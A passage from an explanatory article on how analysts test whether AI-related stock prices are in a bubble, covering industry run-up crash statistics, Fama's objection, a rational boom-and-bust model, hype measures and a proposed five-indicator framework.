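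Chen and colleagues also found that the relationship between technology and share prices was unstable in both periods. Tesla and Apple still showed explosive prices after the correction, but Sarkar and Wells found no sustained episode at Apple, so results for single companies depend on the method.

An analyst can instead test the price-to-earnings ratio, which removes any price growth that earnings have matched. The S&P 500's forward price-to-earnings ratio fell during 2026, so it wasn't exploding, but this test can't detect an earnings bubble.

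### What happened after past run-ups

Another approach is to look at what usually follows a very large rise. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) found 40 cases since 1928 in which a US industry's shares had returned at least 100% in two years, both in total and relative to the market. In 21 of those cases the industry then crashed, defined as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years. In an ordinary two-year period, an industry had a 14% chance of a crash.

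They repeated the exercise with other thresholds and with sectors in other countries from 1987 to 2012.

| Two-year gain of at least | US run-ups | Crashed | US return relative to market, next two years | Foreign run-ups | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% | 74 | 53% |
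| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% | 51 | 67% |

Of the 40 industries that gained 100%, 21 then crashed. Those 21 trailed the market by an average of 29% over two years, while the other 19 beat it by an average of 31%, so the average industry roughly kept pace with the market.

Even investors who correctly predicted a crash would have had trouble profiting from it. In the cases that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average and peaked six months after the industry first met the 100% threshold. Computer hardware stocks met it in March 1999, doubled again over the next year, and by March 2001 were 32% below their March 1999 level.

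The run-ups that crashed differed from the others in some ways. Volatility had been rising, and the newer companies in the industry had done better than the older ones. About 34% of companies had recently issued a significant amount of stock, compared with 22% where there was no crash. The rise had been steeper towards the end, with 123 percentage points of the gain coming in the second year, compared with 91 in the others. The whole market's CAPE averaged 25 before the crashes and 19 in the other cases.

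Sales growth did not help predict crashes in the US, because sales had grown quickly in almost all of the run-ups. This weakens a common defence of AI shares. Nvidia's revenue shows that demand exists, but industries with real and growing revenue crashed about half the time. Heavy trading did not help predict crashes either, although many accounts of bubbles emphasise it.

With eleven features and only 40 cases, some features were bound to look useful by chance. Under the strictest correction for this that Greenwood and colleagues describe, a feature needs a t-statistic (its effect divided by its standard error) of about 3.01. For predicting US crashes, the steepness of the rise came closest, at 2.99. The features did much better as a group, and several also worked in the foreign data. But the 40 cases aren't independent, because eight of the 21 crashes came from two booms, those of the late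 1920s and the late 1990s.

By late 2026 some of the warning signs were present for AI. The CAPE was 38.9, and Oracle, SpaceX and Anthropic had all sold or planned to sell shares. But the issuance measure counts how many companies sell stock, so a few giant sales hardly change it, and Nvidia was returning cash to its shareholders. The crash rates apply to whole industries, so they can't be used for a single share such as Micron or for the S&P 500.

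### Fama's objection

Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". By that definition, the test for a bubble is the average return after a run-up. If industries whose share prices have doubled go on to match the market, an investor gains nothing by selling all of them, and anyone who later calls them bubbles is relying on hindsight.

Greenwood and colleagues agree with him about average returns after a gain of 100%, but they argue that some outcomes are predictable. The chance of a crash clearly rises with the size of the run-up, and features such as rising volatility also predict lower returns. If these industries crash more often because they are riskier, as a defender of efficient markets could argue, investors should earn more on average for accepting that risk. After the 40 US run-ups, they instead earned 10% less over two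 years than on safe government debt, though with so few cases a difference that large could easily be chance.

So an investor could rationally hold less of an industry because of a run-up, even without expecting a below-average return. A 53% chance of losing 40% or more matters a great deal to someone who will need the money within two years.

### How a rational market can boom and bust

Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offer an explanation for how technology shares could soar and crash even if investors are rational. Part of the explanation is uncertainty about growth. A share that will pay a dividend of 6 next year, with a required return of 8% and certain dividend growth of 3%, is worth 120. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the share is worth either 86 or 200, and the average is 143. The uncertainty raises the price by 19% because high growth adds more value than low growth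 takes away. When investors learn which growth rate is right, the price jumps to 200 or falls to 86.

Their 2009 paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, adds a change in risk. At first only a few small companies use the new technology, so investors can easily diversify against the risk that it fails. As adoption spreads, everyone's income starts to depend on it, and investors demand a higher return, which lowers prices even if the technology is doing well. Say the share is expected to pay 6 and investors require 7%, which makes it worth 150. Good news raises the expected payment to 6.6, but the required return rises to 9%, so the share's value falls 27% to 110.

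In this model nobody can predict the fall, because investors don't know in advance that the technology will spread. If they did, they would already demand the higher return. The boom and bust look obvious later because people study only the technologies that took over the economy, such as railways and the internet.

The model fits AI's growing weight in share indices, and it predicts that the betas of AI shares will rise as adoption spreads, which an analyst can check. But a higher required return is unlikely to explain a very large crash on its own. For a price to fall 78%, as the Nasdaq did after March 2000, the gap between the required return and growth has to become about 4.5 times as wide, for example by going from 2 percentage points to 9. Investors must also have cut their growth forecasts, and the model alone can't show whether those forecasts had been reasonable. The finding that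 volatility and other features predict poor returns after a run-up also counts against the view that every such fall is unpredictable.

### Why stories are hard to test

AI shares are especially hard to test for overpricing because investors are paying for a story about the future, and that story changes along with the price, as the shifting fears of 2026 showed. Believers can explain a rise as progress and a fall as a temporary scare, while sceptics can explain the same moves as a bubble growing or bursting, so no price move proves either group wrong.

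The usual historical comparisons are also biased, because people remember the booms that burst. An analyst who compares AI only with railways and the dot-com boom has chosen two that ended in crashes. US health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years, but few people list them among technology manias. Greenwood and colleagues avoid this bias by applying one rule to every industry.

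Overpricing is even harder to test for when payoffs are distant. For the share worth 120, with a required return of 8% and growth of 3%, cash paid after the tenth year makes up 62% of the value. If growth is 6%, it makes up 83%. Ten years of perfect profit data would therefore leave most of the valuation untested.

### Measuring the story itself

Some researchers count mentions of AI in news reports and on companies' calls with investors, or use software to score how optimistic the language is. These measures can show that attention is rising and which companies receive it, but they can't show that the attention is excessive, because a real breakthrough also produces headlines. Companies also have a reason to mention AI even when it earns them nothing.

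Wang and Chen describe a more ambitious method, proposed by Cao and colleagues in 2025, that combines text with price patterns. It uses a price model in which a bubble grows at an accelerating rate and price swings become more frequent as a critical date approaches. The model has seven adjustable numbers, so it can fit many price histories, including some with no bubble. Cao and colleagues use it to label past bubbles, then train a neural network on those labels and measures of sentiment and hype to score how likely a bubble is. Because the network learns to reproduce the price model's labels, errors in those labels can make its scores unreliable.

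A hype score is more useful when investors compare it with fundamentals. Wang and Chen suggest checking whether attention grows faster than analysts' forecasts, and whether it predicts fundraising better than it predicts revenue. If mentions of AI double at a software company while its expected revenue stays the same, and the company then sells shares, investors have good reason to be suspicious.

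### Combining five kinds of evidence

Because each test has a different weakness, Wang and Chen propose using five kinds of evidence together. An analyst would measure each company's exposure to AI, estimate its fundamental value under several scenarios, test its price for explosive growth, measure hype and share issuance, and check whether its capital spending can pay for itself. She would assess chips, cloud computing, data centres, AI models, applications and start-ups separately, then give each segment one of four labels, from "buildout" through "boom" and "bubble risk" to "fragile bubble".

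Separating the segments is sensible, because chipmakers can have solid profits while start-ups that use their chips have none. But Wang and Chen only propose this framework. They specify the data and an equation for predicting large falls, but report no new estimates. They base their conclusion, that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics", on a review of other people's evidence.

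Wang and Chen expect the clearest signs of a bubble in private AI companies, application software and speculative data centres, and weaker signs in profitable chip and infrastructure leaders. Sarkar and Wells found explosive prices mostly among the chipmakers. The two can be reconciled because Wang and Chen's prediction applies after accounting for revenue and profit margins, which Sarkar and Wells didn't adjust for. Nobody can run the same price test on private companies, since they have no daily share price. Anthropic had been trading for only about two weeks by early December 2026, which was too short for the test to give a useful result.

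Five indicators also provide less evidence than they seem to. A rising share price widens the valuation gap, attracts headlines and encourages companies to issue stock, so it can trigger several indicators at once. If the correlation between each pair of indicators is 0.5, averaging all five removes only as much noise as averaging 1.7 independent ones. An analyst also has to decide how much weight to give each indicator, and too few separate booms have ended in crashes to estimate five weights with any confidence.
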